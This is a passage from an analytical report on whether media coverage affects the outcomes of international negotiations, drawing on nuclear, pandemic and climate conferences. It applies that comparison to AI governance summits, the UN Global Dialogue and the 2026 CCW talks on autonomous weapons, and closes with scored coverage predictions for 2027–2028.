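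The Board is closing because its mandate runs out in 2026. WHO and the World Bank, which created it, are not known to have explained publicly why they did not extend the mandate. An article in Health Policy Watch says the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks efforts to have vaccines, tests and treatments ready within 100 days of a new threat, will also close because its mandate is ending. The article warns that losing both bodies will widen the gaps in what the world knows about its readiness.

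Some officials and experts would prefer a single system to several overlapping ones. The secretariat reported a "clear appetite" for one consolidated framework after the two bodies close, in a summary of its own work (IPPS, 2026). One staff member of an international organisation told the Independent Panel that if there were a new pandemic, someone would immediately invent yet another scorecard. This preference may have made the Board easier to give up, but these statements do not show that anyone decided to close it for that reason.

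The Independent Panel lists other weaknesses. The Board had too small a budget and no mandate to report to the World Health Assembly, the World Bank's governing bodies or the United Nations. The panel also found it hard to know whether the Board's messages were reaching national and regional decision-makers. Neither the panel nor any other known source says that WHO and the Bank let the Board lapse because too few people were listening.

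## Whether public attention changes what the meetings achieve

Campaigners want more coverage of these meetings because they expect it to influence governments, but many negotiators believe they reach agreement more easily when few people are watching.

### The case for attention

When a government blocks an agreement in private, outsiders may not know who was responsible. If reporters name the government, it may have to explain itself to its allies and voters. When Do Hung Viet declined to put the last draft to the nuclear conference in May 2026, he spared both the United States and Iran that embarrassment. Some governments welcome outside pressure because it gives them an excuse for decisions that are unpopular at home. The World Trade Organization publishes its dispute panels' rulings partly for this reason.

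Coverage also attracts leaders, who can make concessions that their delegates have no authority to offer. A government that expects public attention will want something to announce. Many countries pledged to cut their emissions before the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009. A month after the conference ended, the climate convention's secretariat called these pledges a great success and said the world could expect governments to honour them (UNFCCC 2010). Campaigners can quote a public pledge back at the government that made it.

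Coverage can have these effects without changing anyone's mind. In *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006) argue that politicians respond to the news mainly because they think it shows what voters care about, whether or not it does.

### The case for quiet negotiation

Negotiators usually have to give something up, which is harder in front of the people who will dislike it. Suppose a rich country would pay up to $60 billion into a fund, and poorer countries would accept anything above $50 billion. They could settle on any sum in between. But if the rich country's minister tells reporters that she will never pay more than $45 billion, and would lose her job by backing down, no deal is possible.

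A negotiator who publicly commits to a position may do so only to get a better deal. Hagemann and Franchino (2016), in *Transparency vs efficiency?*, explain that one negotiator can gain from such a commitment, but that the talks are more likely to fail when several make one. Stasavage (2004), in *Open-door or closed-door?*, adds that voters cannot be sure a negotiator shares their views, so a negotiator may refuse to compromise in public to prove that she does. He found support for this theory in disputes about publicity in eighteenth-century parliaments and in the European Union.

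Publicity also raises expectations. If newspapers have spent months describing a conference as the last chance for a historic treaty, a modest agreement will look like a defeat, and a leader may not want to accept one. Leaders may also come mainly to be seen. A president who attends a summit for a day can give a speech and be photographed without conceding anything.

### What happened when negotiations became more open

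Much of the research on secrecy concerns the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate EU laws. The Council began releasing far more of its records after new rules took effect in 2001. Its members had long argued that they needed to meet in private to speak freely and work efficiently. Because members used this argument to refuse requests for documents, as Novak and Hillebrandt note, they had an interest in making it.

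Hagemann and Franchino examined the Council's legislative work from 1999 to 2014 and interviewed 23 politicians and senior officials. They found that publishing the records helped governments agree and did not cause gridlock or prolong negotiations. They use a model of bluffing to explain why it helped.

In the model, one government demands a change to a draft law and threatens to block the law otherwise. The others do not know whether it means it. Say the original draft is worth 10 to them, the amended draft 6, and no law at all 0. If they reject the change, they get 10 when the threat is a bluff and nothing when it is real. Accepting is therefore better as long as

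probability of a bluff < value of the amended draft ÷ value of the original draft

which here is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. If they think the chance of a bluff is 80%, rejecting is worth 8 on average and they will take the gamble, even though the talks collapse one time in five. Published records make bluffing costly, because everyone can later see that a government voted for a text it had called unacceptable. Fewer governments then bluff, and the others can believe the threats that remain.

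But the ministers also found ways to keep talking privately. Kleine (2024), in *Negotiating with your mouth full*, found that informal breaks in Council meetings increased substantially between 1990 and 2019, especially lunches, at which nobody took minutes. Ministers often used these breaks to discuss controversial subjects. The breaks were associated with rules that made the formal meetings more open, and with worries about Eurosceptic opposition at home.

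The two findings are compatible. Governments can benefit from a public record of where each of them stands and still need a private place to work out a compromise. However, neither study measured press coverage, and the Council differs from a Review Conference. Council members negotiate with each other all the time, so a reputation for bluffing is damaging, whereas many delegates to an NPT conference will not meet in that setting again for five years.

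Openness may also make agreements more equal. In a laboratory experiment, *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman found that when participants had to compete with each other, they used private messages to seek favours from whoever held power. When the experimenters made all messages public, the participants competed less and the results were more equal. Small states may find this attractive, but an equal division is useless if the powerful states refuse to sign it.

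### How far coverage moves governments

Walgrave and Van Aelst compared 19 studies of whether news coverage changes what politicians attend to. Eight found a strong effect, four a considerable one, and seven little or none. They concluded that the results differed largely because the researchers had measured different things. Every study that found a strong effect had looked at what Walgrave and Van Aelst call symbolic agendas, such as presidential speeches. Studies of laws and spending found much weaker effects, and one study of budgets found no link with coverage.

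One would expect this if reacting to the news is easier than changing policy. A minister can express concern the same afternoon, but she has to find votes, negotiate with colleagues and perhaps set up an agency before she can spend money. Reporters have usually moved on by then. Walgrave and Van Aelst therefore expect fast reactions to be mostly symbolic and substantial ones to be slow.

Their review gives some reasons to expect coverage of nuclear and pandemic risk to have an effect. The media seem to have more influence on subjects that people cannot observe for themselves, and one of the 19 studies found that coverage contributed considerably to growing political attention to global warming between 1985 and 1992. Other findings are reasons to doubt an effect. Politicians are more likely to act when one institution is clearly responsible, but nearly 200 governments share responsibility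 for a treaty. Coverage also has more influence when many outlets report the same thing in the same way for a long time, but the known coverage of the nuclear conferences and the GPMB's reports came in short bursts.

Most of these studies were about American domestic politics, and none appears to have examined a treaty conference. According to *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda*, researchers published more than 30 further studies between 2005 and 2015, covering a wider range of countries. Van Aelst (2014) argues in the review *Media, political agendas and public policy* that the media also influence policy by how they define an issue, an influence that a count of speeches and laws can easily miss.

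### Copenhagen, Cancún and Paris

The Copenhagen conference was supposed to produce a new climate treaty. It drew about as much attention as an international negotiation can get, and roughly 120 leaders came. On the last day the delegates only "took note" of the Copenhagen Accord, a short text written by a small group of leaders.

Yvo de Boer, then head of the UN climate secretariat, partly blamed the leaders' presence. In a letter to colleagues, quoted in Mail & Guardian's *Danes' bias sank climate change talks* (2010), he wrote that inviting them had "seriously backfired" because they arrived early and the process "became paralysed". He also blamed a draft that the Danish hosts had shown to a few countries shortly before the conference. He considered it biased towards rich countries. Its leak to the Guardian hardened positions further, according to the Danish journalist Per Meilstrup. PBS's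 *Tempers rise over Danish text at climate summit* reported an impromptu protest by African campaigners, although Al Gore said such leaks were normal and people should not make too much of this one.

Delegates at Copenhagen complained mostly about secrecy, which weakens the summit's value as evidence for quiet negotiation. For *The management of multilateral negotiations*, Monheim (2015) interviewed 55 negotiators, UN officials, organisers and observers. All of them said the Copenhagen process was not transparent, and 97% said it excluded people. About 30 leaders negotiated the final deal while some 90 others waited outside, and several of the excluded governments then objected to the text because of how it had been written. The Danish prime minister, who was presiding, told the hall that he did not know "your rules".

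Copenhagen was highly visible to the public, but most delegates could not see what was happening in the small rooms. People arguing about "transparency" often confuse openness to the public with openness to delegates. A chair can keep every delegation informed without admitting reporters.

A year later, in Cancún, governments did reach agreement. Monheim argues that their interests and relative power had barely changed but that the Mexican hosts ran the meeting much better. The hosts wrote no text of their own and let any delegation join the informal talks. Of his interviewees, 76% called the process transparent and 87% inclusive. People may judge a process more kindly when it ends well, so these percentages probably exaggerate how much better the meeting was run. Monheim acknowledges that governments in Cancún could also build on the previous year's compromises. They also worked with less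 public attention and presumably lower expectations. Comparing the two meetings cannot show how much each of these factors contributed.

The 2015 Paris meeting also drew heavy press coverage, though less than Copenhagen by MeCCO's count, and it produced a treaty. *Paris Agreement on Climate Change* notes that the treaty closely resembles the accord that many governments had rejected in 2009. According to the Fridtjof Nansen Institute's *How France delivered COP21* (2026), the French hosts had studied Copenhagen for years and promised to include every delegation. The institute advises future hosts to manage expectations and get the major powers to agree beforehand. The United States and China had negotiated a climate deal in secret in 2014. Because Paris combined a very public deadline with a good deal of quiet preparation, it does not clearly support either side of the argument.

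### The health regulations of 2024

On 1 June 2024, the last day of that year's World Health Assembly, governments adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations by consensus. They had negotiated for two years, and Think Global Health describes sleep-deprived nights in the final week. The amendments created the "pandemic emergency" level of alarm, required each state to set up a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations, and added provisions on fair access to medical products.

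The same Assembly failed to finish the Pandemic Agreement, which governments had been negotiating separately, and extended the deadline by up to a year (PAHO, *World Health Assembly agreement reached on wide-ranging, decisive package of amendments*, 2024). The agreement and the amendments are useful to compare because they went to the same delegates in the same week. The agreement had attracted fact-checks, petitions and claims that WHO was about to take over national governments. The amendments seem to have had only modest coverage in the general press, although there is no count of it.

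The substance of the dispute explains the delay in finishing the pandemic agreement at least as well as publicity does. The amendments succeeded with less public attention, but opponents attacked them too, and the agreement was harder to negotiate. Its most difficult part, the annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines, involves money and property. Governments adopted the main agreement in 2025 with the opposition still active, but the annex is unfinished. In November 2026 they repeated their aim of completing it by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)).

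### Deadlock without an audience

Low public attention did not make compromise easy at the NPT conferences, which suggests that attention is not the main obstacle. In 2026 the decisive bargaining took place in private and few general reporters followed it, but the United States and Iran still would not give way. The 2010 conference, which produced an agreement, had more attention from leaders and probably from the American press. This does not show that coverage helped, because President Obama's interest in nuclear weapons may explain both the attention and the agreement.

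Exposure does not always deter a government from blocking a text. Russia was the only country to object to the final document at the 2022 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, and it did so publicly. A government may care little about foreign criticism if its own public approves or hears a different account.

| | Governments agreed | Governments did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy coverage | Paris climate conference, 2015 | Copenhagen climate conference, 2009 |
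| Lighter or unmeasured coverage | Cancún climate conference, 2010; NPT conference, 2010; health regulations, 2024 | NPT conferences, 2015 and 2026; Pandemic Agreement, 2024 |

Some meetings reach agreement and others fail to, with or without heavy coverage. Coverage could still make agreement somewhat more or less likely, but a handful of well-known meetings is too few to tell, particularly because reporters tend to come when governments have something important to decide. The UN General Assembly adopted its pandemic declaration by majority vote, which suggests that the voting rule may matter more.

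### Keeping promises and paying for them

Attention may matter more after a meeting than during it. NPT members made little progress on the disarmament steps they agreed in 2000, and by 2015 they had still not held the Middle East conference they planned in 2010. They had given up little by adopting these texts, and few people outside the specialist press were checking whether they followed through.

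The amended health regulations took effect on 19 September 2025, though 11 of the 196 parties rejected them, according to *Converging infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era*. The following May, WHO considered using the new level of alarm for the Ebola outbreak and judged that the outbreak did not qualify. That part of the reform needed no publicity because WHO could carry it out itself. But WHO relies on governments to set up national authorities and report outbreaks promptly, and it cannot compel them to do so.

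Funding is the hardest test of whether public attention changes what meetings achieve. The Copenhagen Accord promised developing countries $100 billion by 2020, The New York Review of Books reported at the time, so even a failed summit gave campaigners a figure they could use. Within six months, Oxfam warned that rich countries wanted to provide loans instead of grants. Rich countries first reached $100 billion a year in 2022, two years late. The GPMB's 2019 request for WHO's emergency fund was a thousandth of that sum, and the G20 health ministers did not endorse the figure.

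Publicity may not fully explain the difference, because the climate promise was also part of a bargain in which rich countries wanted something in return. The research on budgets suggests that a few days of coverage would not have changed the funding, though longer attention might. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund after COVID-19 had been in the news for two years, but they had also just seen how much damage a pandemic can do.

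Reporters can hold a government to a promise only if somebody has checked whether the government kept it. Climate campaigners can rely on yearly conferences and many organisations for this. For pandemic preparedness, much of the checking fell to the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), which is closing.

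## What the comparison predicts for AI governance meetings

Governments now review the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) at scheduled meetings. Most of these meetings began less than four years ago, so the longer record of the nuclear, health and climate conferences is the best guide to how much attention they will get.

### The AI calendar

The best-known AI meetings are summits for political leaders. The first three were held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, in Seoul in 2024 and in Paris in 2025, according to the Swiss Federal Council. India scheduled the fourth for 16 to 20 February 2026 in New Delhi, according to Rediff's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). There the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, offered to host the next summit in Geneva. Swissinfo reported that the leaders of India and Brazil were present, and that the United Arab Emirates will host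 in 2028.

The Geneva summit is due on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will organise it. The summits are not based on a treaty, and each host sets its own theme. Britain called its meeting an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit.

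The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every government, and to companies, researchers and campaign groups. Its purpose, according to the UN page *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is to discuss cooperation and share lessons. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, when a 40-member scientific panel presented a report. La Télé put attendance at several thousand people from more than 170 countries. The UN page listed Secretary-General António Guterres among the featured guests, but only one head of government, the prime minister of Luxembourg. The next Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

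The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the oldest of the three forums, is a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as mines and booby traps, through separate protocols. Its members hold a Review Conference about every five years. The seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Its main subject was autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots" and which can select and attack targets without human intervention.

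### The weapons conference of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference works much like the NPT's. Both rely on consensus, although the NPT's draft rules allow a vote as a last resort. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the CCW doesn't allow a vote even to settle procedural disputes. Løvold writes a newsletter for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder criticised the conference's outcome.

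Governments had to decide whether to start negotiating a binding protocol on autonomous weapons. Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for doing so. On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), summarising a Guardian report. The group, led by Ireland, wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Russia and the United States opposed any timetable for binding rules.

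The first dispute was over observers' right to speak. The European Union has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and only in a "non-politicised manner". Under its proposal, the whole observers' session would have to stop if any member complained of a breach. Ireland objected that this would give Russia "a prospective veto" over what observers said. The dispute had already prevented two smaller CCW meetings on 12 and 13 November from adopting an agenda.

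Russia then blocked the agenda of the Review Conference itself on the opening day, according to *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (Arete News, 2026). Another agenda dispute arose in April 2026, when the UN Disarmament Commission suspended its opening meeting because the United States refused to discuss emerging technology there, according to *UN Disarmament Commission Suspends Meeting over U.S. Objections* (Flatoff, 2026).

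Delegates got around Russia's veto by negotiating informally. This let the talks go ahead, but behind closed doors, off camera and without the observers. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the EU was among those shut out. Russia had therefore achieved much of what it wanted on observers before the real negotiation began. Reporters had to rely on what delegates told them in the corridors.

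By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. If all 98 belonged to the treaty, they made up about three-quarters of its members. The majority still gave way over the last two days. The table follows the account of the final night in Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

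| Time | What the draft asked governments to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
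| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. A group of government experts will report back in 2028. The decision does not settle whether the instrument will be binding, and the words "by consensus" allow Russia or the United States to block a binding one.

Russia was the most visible opponent of binding rules. Stanciuc writes that two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted them. A Brazilian diplomat said that the countries pressing for rules softened their position because they feared leaving with nothing.

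Officials and campaigners disagreed about what the conference had achieved. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called it a "significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). This praise is partly justified, because the experts' previous mandate covered only elements of an instrument. But Løvold is right that governments could spend two years on the new task and produce only voluntary guidelines.

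### Who reported the weapons conference

Several large news organisations covered the conference, some of them long before it opened, though no count of articles is known. Reuters reported on 4 September that US and Russian opposition had cast doubt on the outcome (Le Poidevin, 2026, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*). Løvold links to a Washington Post article of 26 September on how the two countries had weakened the talks, and to a France 24 story published two days before the opening. The Guardian published its preview on 6 November.

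During the week, Euronews covered both the opening, in *Countries to decide future of 'killer robots' at UN conference* (2026), and the deadlock, in *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026), which it published in 13 languages. The Associated Press reported the outcome from Geneva in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News, and the American broadcaster NPR reported it from there in *Killer robots* (2026). The Guardian also covered the end of the talks, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). In Singapore, CNA published a story with the same headline as the agency's, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), less than two hours after the deal.

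This is more coverage than anyone has found for the NPT conference six months earlier. Part of the difference may be that recent stories are easier to find. But the weapons conference also had advantages. It lasted five days and a night, so an editor could follow all of it in a week. Reporters could name the country holding up the talks, while the president of the NPT conference had refused to name one. The campaigners had an existing coalition and a memorable name for the weapons, and the Red Cross and Pope Leo XIV had called for binding rules.

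Interest in AI probably helped too. Euronews filed both its stories under technology news, where readers wouldn't normally expect a disarmament conference. One way to test this is to count how many articles the same newspapers published on this conference and on the treaty's previous Review Conference, in December 2021. The earlier conference took place before chatbots made AI a daily news subject, and it also failed to agree on new rules after Russian and American opposition, according to Amnesty International's *Geneva*. Fortune (2021) covered that failure, so the subject already had some appeal. A large increase in articles would suggest that interest in AI drew attention to the later meeting. The two conferences had similar opponents and the same consensus rule, although the Pope's appeal and the wars in between would complicate the comparison.

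### Coverage of the summits and the Dialogue

No one appears to have published a count for the leaders' summits either, but large news organisations did report on them. The BBC, Reuters and the Guardian all ran stories when the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration in Paris in February 2025.

A summit in a separate series on military AI drew the same kind of coverage a year later. Officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, to consider a non-binding 20-point declaration on subjects such as human oversight of weapons. The trade publication Capacity led with the missing signatures in *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026).

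The known coverage of the UN Dialogue comes mainly from the host country. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reported a speech by Albert Rösti, a member of the Swiss government. La Télé carried a Swiss news agency story on the same speech, with the date of the 2027 summit in the headline. The Dialogue had no decision to report on its opening day, so the news was that leaders would meet elsewhere. Other outlets may well have covered Guterres's appearance or the scientific panel's report.

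### The same week as the climate conference

The weapons conference took place entirely during COP31, which opened in Antalya on 9 November and closed two days late, on 22 November, according to Xinhua's *Extended COP31 concludes in Türkiye without overarching deal* (2026). Both meetings made decisions by consensus and ended that weekend without the main text many governments wanted. Governments in Antalya still agreed on 36 agenda items, as Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* reports, so journalists had other results to write about.

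Far more people reported on the climate conference, and specialist publications followed every strand of the talks. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), written by a team of reporters, summarises the outcome and has an estimated reading time of 102 minutes. Løvold's account of the final night in Geneva, the most detailed known account of the weapons talks, takes a few minutes to read. On 20 November, the list of trending topics on Euronews' website included COP31 but not the weapons conference. This is weak evidence, because such lists tend to favour subjects with a permanent page.

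It is unclear whether the Antalya meeting reduced coverage of the Geneva meeting. It probably did not draw reporters away, since climate correspondents went to Turkey while journalists based in Geneva or covering technology wrote about the weapons. It may have reduced the front-page space and editorial comment given to Geneva. Newspapers in several countries published opinion pieces about the failure in Antalya, but no comparable set of pieces about the failure in Geneva is known.

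### Scoring the AI meetings

The table scores the AI meetings the same way the earlier table scored the nuclear, health and climate events. The last column, on the constituency, is new and does not count toward the total.

| Event | Interval | Length | Rank | Access | Deadline | Headline result | Design total | Constituency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' summit | − roughly yearly | + two days in 2027 | + heads of government | ± press access, private talks | + last day | ± voluntary declaration | 2 | ± companies and critics with different aims |
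| UN Global Dialogue | − yearly | + two days | ± ministers, one prime minister | + open discussion | − nothing to decide | − no negotiated agreement | −1 | − no known campaign aimed at it |
| CCW Review Conference | + five years | ± five days and a night | − mostly ambassadors | − observers shut out, talks off camera | + last day | ± agreement with unsettled legal force | 0 | + established coalition and the Red Cross |

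These scores predict that the leaders' summits will get the most coverage and the Dialogue the least. The Dialogue's known coverage fits its low score. The weapons conference scores only one point higher, but many more large outlets are known to have reported on it. The most likely reasons are its constituency and the conflict over Russia's veto, which the table barely accounts for.

The Dialogue could gain a constituency. In June 2026, three weeks before it opened, critics of the G7 held a counter-summit in Geneva about AI and inequality, according to Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* (2026). Organised critics of AI had therefore already gathered in the Dialogue's host city, but in response to a meeting of powerful leaders.

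### Whether AI is too prominent to be ignored

Public interest in AI may be too high for its governance meetings to go unnoticed. Many people use AI every day, the heads of the leading companies are famous, and investors have put very large sums into it. Accidents and misuse also give reporters new stories that don't depend on diplomacy. On this view, the NPT's members had none of these advantages when they met in New York, because most readers rarely think about nuclear weapons.

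But nuclear weapons are often in the news too, and the NPT conference still gets little attention. Drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, according to UN figures that NPR cited in its report on the weapons talks. Newspapers would report a drone attack whether or not diplomats were discussing autonomous weapons that week.

A prominent subject even makes it harder for a meeting to produce a visible peak. Take the imaginary group of newspapers that prints 1,000 articles a day, and suppose that 60 of them are ordinarily about AI. If a conference added six articles a day, its lift would be

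66 ÷ 60 = 1.1

which is the same as for the imaginary nuclear conference, although that one added only two articles a day. To match the lift of about 1.5 that German newspapers showed in the opening week of a climate conference, the AI meeting would have to add 30 articles a day. A low lift for AI would therefore not prove that reporters had ignored the meeting. Anyone testing the question needs to count the articles that name the meeting as well.

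The argument that prominent people will attract coverage is stronger for the leaders' summits than for the other meetings. Company heads attend the summits, and an interview with one of them can become a story even if governments decide nothing. Company heads have little reason to attend a week of negotiations over whether a text should say "negotiate" or "elaborate". Even if one came to Geneva, the reporters who followed might write mostly about the company. As at the Nuclear Security Summits, famous attendees would increase coverage without ensuring that readers learned what governments had agreed.

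### Whether AI meetings will follow the climate conferences

The climate conferences were not always so prominent, and supporters of international AI rules can reasonably hope that AI summits will also gain attention over time. The peak in German coverage became consistently large only in the 2010s, after more than 15 climate conferences, and Geneva will be only the fifth AI summit.

AI governance shares some features with climate governance. Its new scientific panel could produce regular findings for reporters to cover, as the IPCC does for climate change. Governments compete to host AI summits, and leaders attend them. La Télé reports that the Swiss government wants the 2027 summit to connect work on standards more closely with science and technology. This would bring together subjects that now have separate meetings.

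That separation is the main weakness of the comparison. At a climate conference, leaders, scientists, campaigners and negotiators meet in one place, and governments have to return the next year under a treaty they have already joined. The AI summits bring leaders together without a treaty, the Dialogue includes scientists but can't decide anything, and the CCW hosts negotiations only on weapons. Reporters therefore have no single meeting at which to ask whether governments kept last year's AI promises.

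Linking the AI summits to a treaty and a scientific panel might still not draw much public attention, since the biodiversity conferences have both and draw little. The AI summits lack the kind of decision that brought leaders to the Copenhagen climate conference, and none planned for 2027 or 2028 is known to have a binding agreement to conclude. If leaders were due to sign one, the comparison with the climate conferences would be much more convincing.

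Governments could also move the weapons talks to a different forum. Before the November conference, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway and others to prepare a process outside the CCW, like the one that produced the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Willing states could then finish a text without Russia or the United States. Reporters would have a clear result to cover, but the most heavily armed countries might not attend the meeting. The states that negotiated the nuclear ban treaty accepted the same trade-off, and most of the known close coverage of the treaty's December 2026 conference was in Japan.

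### Predictions for 2027 and 2028

The predictions below cover articles in the Guardian, the New York Times, the Washington Post, Le Monde and the Times of India. Only articles by the newspapers' own staff count, because reprinted agency stories would inflate the total. "Articles on" a meeting are those that name it, or that name its host city and describe it as an AI or weapons meeting. For overall AI coverage, the ordinary period is the same weekdays in the four weeks ending two weeks before the meeting, which keeps most previews out of the baseline.

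| Date | Prediction | Confidence | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2027 | The five newspapers publish fewer than ten articles on the UN Dialogue between the day before it opens and the day after it closes | 85% | Ten articles or more |
| 20–23 June 2027 | They publish at least 15 articles on the Geneva summit, and at least three times as many as on the Dialogue | 80% | Fewer than 15, or less than three times as many |
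| 21–22 June 2027 | The attention lift for AI as a whole is below 1.3 | 70% | A lift of 1.3 or more |
| 28 June–4 July 2027 | They publish less than a third as many articles on the Geneva summit as in the week before | 85% | A third as many or more |
| All of 2027 | The Dialogue, the Geneva summit and the CCW's annual meeting all miss the five busiest weeks for AI coverage | 65% | Any of the three falls in one of those weeks |
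| During 2028 | The CCW meeting that receives the experts' report gets fewer articles than the November 2026 conference | 65% | As many articles or more |
| During 2028 | Of the Geneva and Emirates summits, the one with more G7 heads of government gets more articles | 75% | The one with fewer gets as many or more |
| By 31 December 2028 | CCW members have adopted neither a binding protocol on autonomous weapons nor a mandate that commits them to negotiate one | 90% | They adopt either |

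The thresholds and percentages are judgements, because nobody has published the counts for the 2023 to 2026 meetings needed to calculate them. A prediction lapses if its meeting does not take place in the year given. The prediction comparing the two summits also lapses if they attract equal numbers of G7 leaders.

The prediction about the CCW's decision is the safest. Russia and the United States opposed binding rules in both 2021 and 2026, and the new mandate keeps their veto. A terrible attack with autonomous weapons might change their positions, but no new US president is due to take office before January 2029. Talks elsewhere would not refute the prediction. The UN General Assembly, for example, could start them by majority vote.

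Coverage of the CCW in 2028 is harder to predict. An annual meeting normally has less weight than a Review Conference, which makes a fall in coverage more likely. But the experts' report gives the meeting a deadline, and campaigners will have had two years to prepare for it. If coverage rises, it would be worth checking whether a better-known deadline or a recent attack caused the increase.

The prediction about the five busiest weeks is easy to pass by luck. If three meetings fell in separate weeks at random, the chance that all of them would miss the top five out of 52 is

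(47 × 46 × 45) ÷ (52 × 51 × 50) = 73%

The stated confidence is a little lower, because a leaders' summit should add at least some articles. A correct prediction would therefore be only weak evidence that accidents, new products and company news affect coverage more than scheduled meetings do. A wrong one would be more informative, particularly if the Geneva summit fell in one of the five weeks and also produced a lift above 1.3. AI coverage would then have a yearly peak, as climate coverage does, and would have developed it sooner than the early climate conferences suggest.
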